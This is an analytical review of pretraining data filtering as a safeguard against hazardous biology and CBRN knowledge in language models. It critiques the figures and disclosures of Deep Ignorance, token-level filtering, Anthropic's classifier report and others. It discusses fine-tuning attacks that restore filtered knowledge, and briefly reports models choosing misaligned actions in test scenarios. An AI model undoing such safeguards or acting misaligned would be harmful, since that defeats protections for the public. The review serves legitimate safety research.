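Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested the model filtered with the blocklist throughout training. They trained it on about four-fifths of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on the remaining 255, a different kind of attack from that of O'Brien and colleagues, who had trained on scientific papers. The model started at 40.8%, well below the unfiltered model's 52.79% on the full original test, which is modest outside confirmation that the filter lowered its score. It then passed 60% within a few hundred steps at the faster of two training settings,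 but had reached only 47.6% when the run ended at the slower one.

So the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found over 10,000 steps does not carry over to training on test questions. It is unclear whether the model learned much biology, because the group trained it on a thousand of the original questions without removing those that can be answered by shortcuts. The model could have learned what a right answer looks like instead.

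The filtered model still took several times as many steps as most of the unlearned models in the same comparison. This seems to favour filtering, though some of the filtered model's slowness may come from its being a weaker model. The unlearned models were all built on Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model from Meta that reaches 60% almost at once without any safeguard.

In the group's second paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing the filtered model with the unfiltered one from the same release. They again trained on WMDP biology questions, with three runs for each condition. They also changed the weights in ways that make further training faster or slower without changing any of the model's outputs beforehand. The table gives the average scores at the end of training.

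| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Blocklist throughout, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Blocklist throughout, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Another group used a different attack and also found that the filtered model, as released, learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rewriting the filtered model's weights then removed the gap on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it do slightly worse than the filtered model on held-out questions, even though no text had been removed from its training data.

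Rosati and colleagues conclude at one point that the tamper resistance reported for these models is simply an artifact of how the weights are written, but their figures support a weaker claim. On held-out questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has already trained on, the rewritten filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. That difference could be chance, since the three runs varied by about 5 points, but the result is not evidence that the gap is gone. The paper also compares a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model in its released form, and a sped-up unfiltered model might score higher again. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, about 3% of the steps in the original experiment.

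Their theoretical point is better supported. They prove with a small example that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it at once. The model in the example has one adjustable number, a, and predicts a × x when the right answer is x, which is always 1 or −1. Released with a = 0, it predicts 0 every time, so its output carries no information about the answer. Its error is ½(a − 1)², and a single training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1 and the error to zero. Real language models are far more complicated, but the example shows that a model is not necessarily slow to learn hazardous material just because a filter removed all of it. Researchers have to measure how slowly a filtered model learns when attackers choose the most convenient form of the weights.

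Nobody appears to have repeated the original test, 10,000 training steps on scientific papers, with the released models. The closest outside support comes from Glarou and Jaggi, who compared filtering with unlearning in their own, smaller models. They found that filtering worked better than unlearning, and that actively suppressing the subject during pretraining worked better still.

### Nobody seems to have retrained the models

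All of these retests started from finished models and took little compute. One of the long runs by O'Brien and colleagues used about 34 chip-hours. Training one model from scratch took them about 15,600 chip-hours, more than 400 times as much.

The $476,000 computing contract works out to roughly $110,000 per full training run, including any failed attempts it also covered. The released models account for about 2.4 trillion tokens of training, or a little over four full runs, because several of them share a pretraining stage and differ only in annealing. A university group could raise $110,000, but it is a lot to spend on confirming somebody else's result.

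No outside group appears to have published a retraining of the biology-filtered models. The closest work is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave. It compared the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model with new models of the same size, including one trained on a corpus from which a different blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. In test scenarios, that model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

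This shows that the released data and models can support a second large experiment, and that a blocklist can change a model's behaviour on another subject. It does not test the biology claims, and it is not fully independent, because Kyle O'Brien, who is first author of *Deep Ignorance*, is also an author of this paper. Tice and colleagues report that each run took about 20,000 chip-hours, so the original figure looks realistic for anyone planning to retrain a model.

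A checker with a smaller budget could repeat only the annealing stage, starting from one of the released models that stop at the end of pretraining. This would take around 1,400 chip-hours, but it would miss the main effect, because the unfiltered model had already reached 36.06% on the fill-in version before annealing began. Most of the knowledge the filter is supposed to keep out arrives during pretraining, so a real test of the filter has to repeat that stage.

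### Larger models and other knowledge

Even a perfect replication would only confirm the result at 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to build a competitive model, and their unfiltered model contains little of the knowledge that WMDP tests. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can prevent a gain of about 11 points on the fill-in version. Without a filter, a much larger model trained on far more text would learn more of this knowledge. With one, it might still infer some of the missing material from related science left in the data, or learn more from the hazardous documents that the filter missed.

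*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* provides some evidence that filtering becomes more effective as pretraining compute grows. However, that study removed medical text from the training data of its own models, and the trend could change well before the scale of the largest commercial systems. The Deep Ignorance models can't be used to extend the trend because all 18 are the same size.

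The release also doesn't show what happened to knowledge outside WMDP. The biology questions test factual knowledge of six topics, most of which concern viruses, genetic engineering, and the history and methods of bioterrorism. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may also depend on abilities such as interpreting images and using software tools. Their models handle only text and weren't trained to follow instructions, and EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves. An outsider could still learn something useful by asking them new factual questions, but testing whether filtering makes a model worse at planning an experiment, or at working out why one failed, would require a more capable pair of models, one filtered and one not.

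## Other filtering experiments on public data

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest text-filtering experiment whose models anyone can download, but all 18 of those models are the same size. Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford University, and the independent researcher Alec Radford trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference, so the pair tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in, while keeping biology. A medical filter is not hazardous to publish, so they could describe theirs in detail and print samples of the text it flagged.

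### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or removes a whole page, though that decision may be wrong for much of the text on it. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the pages in their corpus as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Their token classifier found medical tokens on about 77% of all pages, so at least 59% of all pages passed the document filter with some medical text in them.

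A token filter decides token by token. Pretraining normally reduces the total error over all the tokens a model predicts:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and mₜ is normally 1 for every token. In loss masking, the milder version of the filter, Rathi and Radford set mₜ to 0 for medical tokens, so the model still reads them as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, the stricter version, they also replace each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads it, though this leaves gaps in sentences. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may learn something about medical words from seeing them in use.

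### How they labelled single tokens

Nobody had a large set of labelled medical tokens, though labelled documents are easy to find or generate. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They used an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second judged which descriptions were medical. Dropping features whose descriptions fitted badly left 600 medical features.

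A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four standard deviations above the average. The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and this repeated until no more tokens qualified. The second step is meant to catch phrases, so that all of "insert the catheter" gets the label and not just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents. The classifier needs the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" could appear on a page about medicine or computer security. So they trained two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined output.

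On web pages, this classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R), so it is high only when both are high. A linear classifier fitted in the same way to ModernBERT-Large, the model O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for their filter, reached 0.812. Rathi and Radford present this as small specialised models beating a large general one. The published settings suggest that the final version's figure of 224 million parameters covers only one reading direction, and that both together have about 448 million, more than ModernBERT-Large's 395 million. The claim still holds, though, because an earlier version with 122 million parameters in total scored 0.880.

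This classifier runs on every token in the corpus because no blocklist filters the text first. By the usual rules of thumb, that takes about 8% as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and proportionally less for a larger one.

### What they disclosed

| Item | What Rathi and Radford published |
|---|---|
| Target definition | Lists of topics that count as medical and topics that do not |
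| Data sources | FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages |
| Classifier and labels | Full recipe, though the definitions and examples in the labelling prompts are cut "for brevity" |
| Threshold | The setting with the best F1 score; no number |
| Discarded fraction | 18% of documents for the document filter; no figure for the main token filter |
| Replacement data | None described |
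| Model size and training tokens | Six sizes, each with the amount of text that makes best use of its compute |
| Test results | Filtered and unfiltered models, mostly as charts |
| Code, data and models | A code repository, neilrathi/token-filtering; a public corpus; no mention of releasing the trained models or classifier |

The important gap is that Rathi and Radford don't report what share of tokens their filter removed for the headline results. They chose the threshold for those results by F1 score, while in side experiments they set it to remove a chosen share of tokens, between 3% and 50%. They do report that 37% of documents are more than 10% medical. If all documents were the same length, the filter would have removed between about 4% and 41% of tokens, which is too wide a range to be useful. Rerunning the classifier on a sample of the public corpus would show the actual share.

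They chose FineWeb-Edu because models trained on ordinary FineWeb did badly on medical tests, even at 1.8 billion parameters. This choice raises the share of text that the filter removes, as does the extra science in O'Brien and colleagues' annealing data.

### Results at six sizes

In experiments with 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford found that token filtering could reduce medical knowledge as much as document filtering while reducing biology knowledge less. They then compared filtered and unfiltered models of increasing size. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both gaps were smaller in smaller models, which is the evidence that filtering works better as models grow.

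The 7,000-fold figure needs careful interpretation because a model's error on text falls slowly as compute C grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−α) for some small α. If α were 0.1, for example, a 7,000-fold cut in compute would make the error 2.4 times as large, and a 30-fold cut would make it 1.4 times as large. A moderate difference in error therefore corresponds to a very large ratio of compute. The models also span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, while 7,000 is nearly four, so Rathi and Radford had to extrapolate the unfiltered models' trend to far less compute than they had used for any of them. The 30-fold figure lies within the range they tested.

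Exam scores are informative only for the 1.8-billion-parameter models, because the smaller ones did too badly even without a filter. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored around chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably, except for a slight drop in biology with token filtering. When the models wrote free-form answers to health questions, those with token filtering were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model according to the paper's text, and as little as a twentieth as often according to a chart caption.

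The paper can include sample answers because its subject is medicine. The document-filtered model was asked how to tell a cold from Covid, and its answer was that colds occur below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. Filtering evidently removed the model's knowledge of colds as an illness but left the meaning of "cold" as a low temperature.

Further training on medical text brought the knowledge back, but the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as a model that had gone through unlearning. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, far below the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues reported for their document filters. The two projects used different subjects, safeguards and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they don't show that a tenfold advantage is a general property of filtering.

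Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through pretraining than when it started at the beginning. A developer that reports filtering "training data" without specifying the stage therefore omits important information.

One worry about filtering is that a model can't learn to refuse questions on a subject missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered models only learn to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That would be enough to refuse a whole subject but not to distinguish topics within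 it, and these models were indeed worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

### When the labels are wrong

Filters for weapons text have to work with imperfect labels, so it matters how fast a filter degrades as the labels get worse. Rathi and Radford tested this by flipping their classifier's decisions at random. The classifier agrees with the autoencoder's labels 89% of the time. If a is that accuracy and r is the share of decisions flipped, the new error rate is

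1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

because a decision ends up right if it was right and stayed, or was wrong and got flipped. Flipping 10% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first few points of extra error did the most harm to the filter, and further errors made less difference.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold and remove much more text. In the experiments, this brought larger models closer to the goal of knowing little about medicine and a lot about everything else, because they could relearn the harmless material from the remaining text. But it also made every model worse overall. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are cheaper to produce, were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels.

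Random flips are an easy test, though. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole type of document, such as lecture transcripts or text in another language, and a model could learn a subject from those documents. O'Brien and colleagues' filter made a similarly systematic error when it flagged French exercises, although it was flagging harmless text rather than missing hazardous text.

### Letting the model learn it, then deleting the part that did

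Because filters miss some documents, developers can also train on the unwanted text but confine what the model learns from it to parameters they can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small share of each layer for the target subject. They let only the reserved parameters change on text labelled as target, and switched them off on text labelled as safe so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained all the parameters as usual on unlabelled text, and set the reserved ones to zero after training.

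This helps with missed documents because the reserved parameters already handle the subject, so unlabelled text about it mostly changes those parameters. The team first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, trying to remove knowledge of Spanish. Ordinary filtering became much less effective when even a little Spanish was left unlabelled, while the new method's effectiveness declined more slowly. The new method reduced English ability somewhat more than filtering did.

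They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target, and compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general knowledge, their method removed more biology knowledge than either filter, but it used about 6% more compute. It was also no harder to undo than strict filtering. Models trained either way needed about seven times as much further training to regain their biology knowledge as a model that had undergone unlearning, and the weakly filtered model needed only slightly less.

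Shilov and colleagues disclose their pipeline well. The corpus and the code are public, the target is a set of article topics, and they describe which parts of the model they reserved. Their account of earlier work shows how easy it is to misreport filter figures. They write that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has 44% precision at 98% recall, and that this led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. The precision and recall are the blocklist's, and they were measured on a test set, not on the training data.

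*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which have many sub-networks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers freeze the parts that all tokens share, let hazardous text update only a set of designated experts, and route general text around those experts. Hazardous knowledge in the ordinary experts should then fade from disuse, and a developer can then delete the designated ones. Glarou and Jaggi instead periodically push the whole model away from the target subject during pretraining, without setting aside any part of it.

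All of these methods still need labels, so most of the nine items matter as much for them as for a filter. They also add a tenth item, because when a developer deletes part of a model before release, outsiders would want to know what happened to the earlier version that still had the knowledge.

### What a harmless subject leaves open

Researchers who filter out medicine, Spanish or general biology can publish their definitions, examples and wrong answers, and anyone can repeat the work without special access. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed, even though their target was WMDP, but researchers filtering out medical text have no reason to withhold what they remove.

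Medicine may be easier to filter than hazardous biology in ways that affect the results. It is more common, which raises a filter's precision. Suppose a filter has 94% recall and 94% precision in a corpus where 18% of documents belong to the target subject. If the share were only 1%, closer to the estimate for hazardous biology in O'Brien and colleagues' web corpus, the same filter's precision would be about 42%.

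Medicine also has a fairly clear boundary. Rathi and Radford could define it by topic, including virology and human physiology and excluding psychiatry and public health. A filter for weapons knowledge has to separate virology documents that share a topic and most of their vocabulary but differ in what a reader could do with them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, and warn that an autoencoder built on a small model may lack the features needed to label tokens in harder subjects.

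Their results are circular in the same way as those on WMDP, because they defined medicine mostly by the topics in the exams they later used as tests.

Rathi and Radford say the trend may reverse in very capable models, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. Their results make it reasonable to expect that filtering medical content works better at larger scale, but I would not assume the 7,000 figure applies to weapons.

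### Leaving out organisms by rule

Developers of biological models can sometimes filter by species, without the stand-in or the classifier. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose, and public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from.

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, an Arc Institute DNA model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, or letters of genetic code. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Protein Set Transformer*, an article about a model of viral proteins, reports that the original Evo's training data left them out too.

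That one sentence and the version of the database describe nearly the whole filter. It has no threshold, and no training labels beyond the database's own records. The Evo 2 team has published the training data, so anyone can check it for viruses that should have been removed. O'Brien and colleagues' second stage is harder to describe because it is a learned classifier with about 395 million parameters. Even with a perfect description of how it was trained, a reader could not tell whether it removes a particular page.

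An exact rule also makes loose paraphrases easy to spot. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary on governing such models, describes the excluded group as viruses that can infect human cells. That rule is narrower, since it would leave in viruses that infect only plants. The commentary adds that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses, as its developers intended. Other researchers have since tested the exclusion, and *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that further training can weaken it.

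The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* is less clear about the filtering for ESM3-open, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, which it covers in two sentences. The developers removed data related to viruses, which is close to a complete rule. They also removed "some proteins" from organisms on a public US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, but the card doesn't identify the proteins, so a reader can't tell whether a given one was in the training data. They filtered the part of the model that describes what a protein does using a blocklist of "potentially harmful keywords", which the card doesn't disclose.

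Developers can also use species records to count what a filter would have removed. *Protein Set Transformer* kept human viruses in its training data and judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the data infect humans. Text filters have no equivalent count because web pages don't come labelled by hazard.

A clearly stated rule can still exclude too much or too little. Excluding every virus that infects animals, plants or fungi removes many that are harmless or useful in research, and it doesn't remove dangerous bacteria. The filter could also fail to catch a sequence whose host record in the database is missing or wrong. But outsiders can debate all of these problems from the published rule alone.

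## Anthropic's 2025 report on filtering weapons information

On 19 August 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reported an experiment in which Chen and colleagues built several classifiers for CBRN content and chose one to run over a pretraining corpus. They then trained models from scratch with and without the text it flagged. They report that filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, cutting the margin above guessing by 33%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

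### The classifiers they compared

The final classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on text labelled hazardous or harmless. It is a "constitutional" classifier, a type based on a written set of rules, which Anthropic also uses to screen users' prompts to its chatbot Claude and Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives one such rule, that Claude should help with college chemistry homework. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how developers use the rules to generate many synthetic prompts and replies, vary their style and language, and train the classifier on the results.

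Chen and colleagues refer readers to that work for details but don't say whether they reused its training examples. This matters because a classifier trained on chatbot conversations might do worse on web pages.

The prompted classifier needs no training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, receives the constitution and a document and outputs whether the document breaks the rules. The team also tried a second constitution that covered "a different aspect of CBRN", but they don't specify which aspect.

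The holdout-loss method compares two models' predictions of the same document. One is an ordinary model. The other, the "canary model", has specialised in hazardous text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a document of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A page probably resembles the text the canary model specialised in if that model has a perplexity of 8 on it and the ordinary model has 12, but probably not if both have 12. The team made one canary model by fine-tuning on hazardous documents and another by putting such documents in the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, which is one not trained to refuse.

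FastText is an older and far simpler tool that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words and otherwise ignores word order. The simplest method matches a document against a list of names associated with CBRN weapons and scores it by the density of matches. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues' two-term rule, a density score adjusts for length: three matches in a 300-word page count a hundred times as much as three in a 30,000-word book. This avoids flagging long harmless documents over a few matches, but it could miss one hazardous passage in a long text.

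Chen and colleagues count six methods but describe seven, since two of their five kinds of classifier have two versions. Leaving out name matching gives six. They excluded it from the accuracy test because it is meant to catch only some kinds of hazardous text.

### A test set written by Claude

The team compared the classifiers on labelled documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the hazardous ones were answers to WMDP questions from a helpful-only version of the same model.

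Anthropic scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. The prompted classifier came first with 0.96 and the fine-tuned one second with 0.94. Different combinations of precision and recall can produce the same F1. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, and it then equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1). For the fine-tuned classifier this minimum is 0.94 ÷ 1.06, or 89%, so it may have missed as many as one in nine hazardous test documents or none at all. For the prompted classifier the minimum is 92%. The fine-tuned classifier could therefore have had the higher recall, which is arguably what a safety filter needs most.

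Chen and colleagues don't state how many documents the test set contained or what share were hazardous, so readers can't work out how often a classifier flagged harmless text.

The documents were probably also easier to sort than real ones. Versions of one model wrote all of them as answers to exam questions, so they lack the variety of the web. The hazardous ones answer WMDP questions, from which the benchmark's creators had removed anything sensitive, and the harmless ones answer school and university questions. Few are likely to be borderline. Because WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions, the F1 scores don't cover those two parts of CBRN.

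### Why a small model scanned the corpus

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken too much computation to run on the whole corpus. With the usual estimates of 2 operations per parameter per token for reading and 6 for training, scanning a corpus with a model of N parameters takes

2N ÷ 6M = N ÷ 3M

times as much computation as training a model of M parameters on it. If the scanning model is as large as the model in training, filtering adds a third to the bill. In an experiment with modest models, the scanner could easily be ten times as large, and filtering would then take more than three times as much computation as training. A scanner a fiftieth of the size of the trained model adds only about 0.7%.

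Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders can't fill in N and M. Chen and colleagues say only that the fine-tuned classifier uses a model "much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku", which was one of Anthropic's smaller models. The holdout-loss method required no less computation than prompting, since it also relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FastText requires orders of magnitude less computation than the small model.

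### The most accurate classifier weakened the filter

The team then tried three filters on real pretraining data: the fine-tuned classifier alone, the fine-tuned classifier alongside name matching, and the fine-tuned classifier followed by the prompted classifier. They trained models on the filtered data and compared how much hazardous knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology each filter removed.

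Name matching brought no consistent benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest the fine-tuned classifier was already catching most documents that contained the listed names.

Adding the prompted classifier, which had the best F1 score, slightly raised the models' scores on hazardous questions above the unfiltered level. In a two-step filter, the second classifier presumably reviews what the first has flagged and clears some of it. That would naturally make the filter somewhat weaker, so it is strange that the filter's effect disappeared.

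Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones on which the prompted classifier did so well. Or the definition of hazardous text may be too subtle to put in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

The rise may well be due to chance. The text doesn't give its size, but on the team's relative scale a score of 1.05, or 5% above the unfiltered model, would be only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The loss of the filter's effect is more interesting, because it suggests that the prompted classifier judged harmless most of the documents whose removal had produced that effect.

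The classifier with the highest F1 score made the worst filter of the three. The team deserves credit for publishing this result, since it undermines their own accuracy test. The fine-tuned classifier's score of 0.94 on the same synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence that it sorts real documents well. The performance of the models trained on the filtered data is better evidence.

The team also read samples of flagged pretraining data and found that the samples matched the information they wanted to remove. They don't say how many samples they read, who judged them or how they were chosen. O'Brien and colleagues did print a dozen examples of what their filter removed. A developer filtering for real weapons information can't print everything it flags, but it could publish how many of the samples it read were correctly flagged, such as 180 out of 200.

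### Training the models in pairs

Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. They don't say what an "example" is. If it is a whole document and the filter mostly removed long papers, the filtered model was trained on fewer tokens. If it is a fixed-length block of text, as is common in pretraining, both models were trained on the same number of tokens.

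For hazardous knowledge, the test was multiple-choice questions from WMDP, with a few solved questions in the prompt. For harmless abilities, the team used chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, the whole of MMLU, mathematics, computer code and ordinary prose. They report nearly all results relative to the unfiltered model. For multiple-choice tests, the formula is

score = (filtered accuracy − guessing) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − guessing)

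A score of 1 means filtering changed nothing, and 0 means it reduced the model to guessing. The relative reduction is 1 minus this score.

Subtracting the 25% guessing rate corrects for answers a model gets right by chance. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ 75%. Dividing the filtered model's accuracy above 25% by the unfiltered model's cancels the 75% and leaves the ratio of their k's. Under these simple assumptions, the score is the share of the original knowledge that remains after filtering.

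Prose and code have no guessing rate, so the team used perplexity instead:

score = 2 − (filtered perplexity ÷ unfiltered perplexity)

The prose and code scores also equal 1 when nothing changes, but they are based on perplexity, so they are in different units. If filtering raises perplexity from 10 to 10.2, the score is 0.98. Perplexity would have to rise by a third, a very large loss of ability, for the score to fall to 0.67, the score on the hazardous WMDP questions. A prose or code score close to 1 is therefore much less reassuring than it looks beside the WMDP score.

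Chen and colleagues say the ordinary chemistry and biology scores are the most important to check, because an overly aggressive filter harmed them most. They found no apparent harm on four of the five tests of harmless capabilities. Mathematics scores were noisier, falling at some filtering thresholds and rising at others. There is no obvious reason for a weapons filter to improve a model's mathematics, so these swings probably show how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to filtering.

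### How much a 33% reduction is

At the threshold the team highlights, 0.939, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% on the hazardous questions and the filtered model 30.8%. The reduction is

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

The arithmetic is right, but the filter lowered raw accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Under the simple guessing assumption above, the unfiltered model could answer about 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 7.7%.

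Neither model knew much. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so this rule, which requires no knowledge of biology, would probably have beaten both models. In the experiment, the filter removed a third of a small amount of knowledge, and a large commercial model would have far more to remove.

Because the denominator is small, modest changes in the inputs change the result substantially. Chen and colleagues attach an error of ±0.4 to each score, and moving both scores to the ends of those ranges gives reductions from about 25% to 41%. The guessing rate matters even more. The calculation assumes that a model without knowledge scores 25%, but wrong options on WMDP are often easy to spot. If these models could score 28% using such shortcuts alone, the same two scores would imply a reduction of 51%.

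Chen and colleagues don't explain what ±0.4 measures, but it is too small to be the standard error for a model answering each question once. That standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the number of questions and p is the accuracy. With p = 0.337 and all 3,668 public WMDP questions, it comes to 0.8 points, twice the stated figure. A standard error of 0.4 points would require about 14,000 questions. The team presumably used far fewer than 3,668, because more than half of WMDP is about cybersecurity, and using fewer questions would make the standard error larger.

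So the ±0.4 probably describes something else, such as how much the score varies when the team repeats the test with different solved questions in the prompt, or retrains the model. A gap of 2.9 points is solid evidence if the team trained several models for each condition and the scores stayed within 0.4 points. But if they only repeated the test on one pair of models, the ±0.4 leaves out the variation between training runs. In either case, some of the uncertainty from the choice of questions cancels when the scores are compared, because both models presumably answered the same ones.

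Each point on the team's curves is a different threshold and needs its own filtered model. The team highlighted one threshold, 0.939, with a good balance between lost hazardous knowledge and preserved ability. Because the results are noisy, choosing the best-looking one tends to overstate how well that threshold works. Training a new pair of models at 0.939 would show by how much, but the team doesn't mention doing so.

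These uncertainties make 33% a rough figure, accurate to perhaps ten percentage points either way, but they give no reason to doubt that filtering lowered the score. A filter that removes text about CBRN weapons ought to lower a score on related questions, and O'Brien and colleagues found larger drops with a similar approach.

### The same formula applied to Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues didn't report relative reductions, but their published scores allow the calculation. On the multiple-choice version of their test, the model with the blocklist throughout training gives

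(42.97 − 35.37) ÷ (42.97 − 25) = 42%

and the model with the classifier added in annealing gives 50%. It is tempting to conclude that their filters worked better than Anthropic's 33%, but the figures don't support a ranking.

Deep Ignorance itself provides the most direct evidence against comparing the two projects' figures. The blocklist model's reduction rises from 42% to 105% on the fill-in version of the test, where the model scored slightly below guessing. Only the form of the questions changed, while the filter, models and subject stayed the same. If that alone can change the figure so much, a gap of 9 or 17 points between two projects with different questions means very little.

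The projects also differ in almost every other respect. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 biology questions that models could answer from the options alone, while Anthropic mentions no such step. Anthropic's normal test included solved questions in the prompt, which O'Brien and colleagues treated as a form of attack and reported separately. O'Brien and colleagues filtered for biology, and Anthropic filtered for all CBRN weapons. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, while Anthropic gives its model size only as "medium".

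Above all, the two projects may have discarded very different amounts of text, which the relative reduction doesn't show. A developer can nearly always get a bigger reduction by discarding more. The Deep Ignorance models show a reduction of 28% with the extra weak filter, which removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, and 42% with the blocklist used throughout, which removed 8.42%. Anthropic's 33% lies between the two, so even judging by the most similar experiment available, Anthropic could have discarded 1% of the corpus or several times that.

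Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the Deep Ignorance project, made a more modest comparison in an online post. He found it exciting that both teams had reached the same broad conclusion by different methods, and he called for more "fully transparent research" into pretraining. The two teams' results do agree, but only on the direction of the effect.

### What Anthropic added afterwards

On 22 August 2025, three days after the report, Anthropic announced the work on X. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Trains 6 CBRN Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic said in the announcement that the best results came from a classifier built on a small model from the "Claude 3 Sonnet series". The report doesn't name this classifier's model family, so Anthropic seems to have added that detail in the announcement.

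The description gives no parameter count, and "a small model" from the Claude 3 Sonnet series is hard to interpret because Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle-sized model of its generation. The description is also second-hand. Another item on the same site, *Anthropic Uses Claude 3 Sonnet Small Model*, names the same family, but it summarises the same post and so isn't independent confirmation. It also suggests that the classifier might detect more than 90% of hazardous text, which is a guess based on other people's benchmarks. Chen and colleagues published no detection rate.

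The announcement also compressed the main result. With filtering, CBRN accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 9%, and the filtered model still did better than chance. Blockchain.News' *AnthropicAI* (2025) gives this as a reduction in accuracy of "33% beyond a random baseline", which a reader could easily take to mean that accuracy fell by a third, or even that it fell below chance.

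Later papers can overstate the work in a different way. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites it and Deep Ignorance for the claim that filtering has shown promise for reducing dangerous capabilities "robustly and effectively". Only Deep Ignorance supports the word "robustly", because Chen and colleagues didn't test robustness. They list it as future work and say researchers should measure how much of the lost ability comes back when someone fine-tunes a filtered model or supplies information in the prompt.

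Anthropic's later post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* mentions the experiment in half a sentence and adds none of the missing figures. It calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filter produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants one version for a vetted virology laboratory and another for the public has to train twice.

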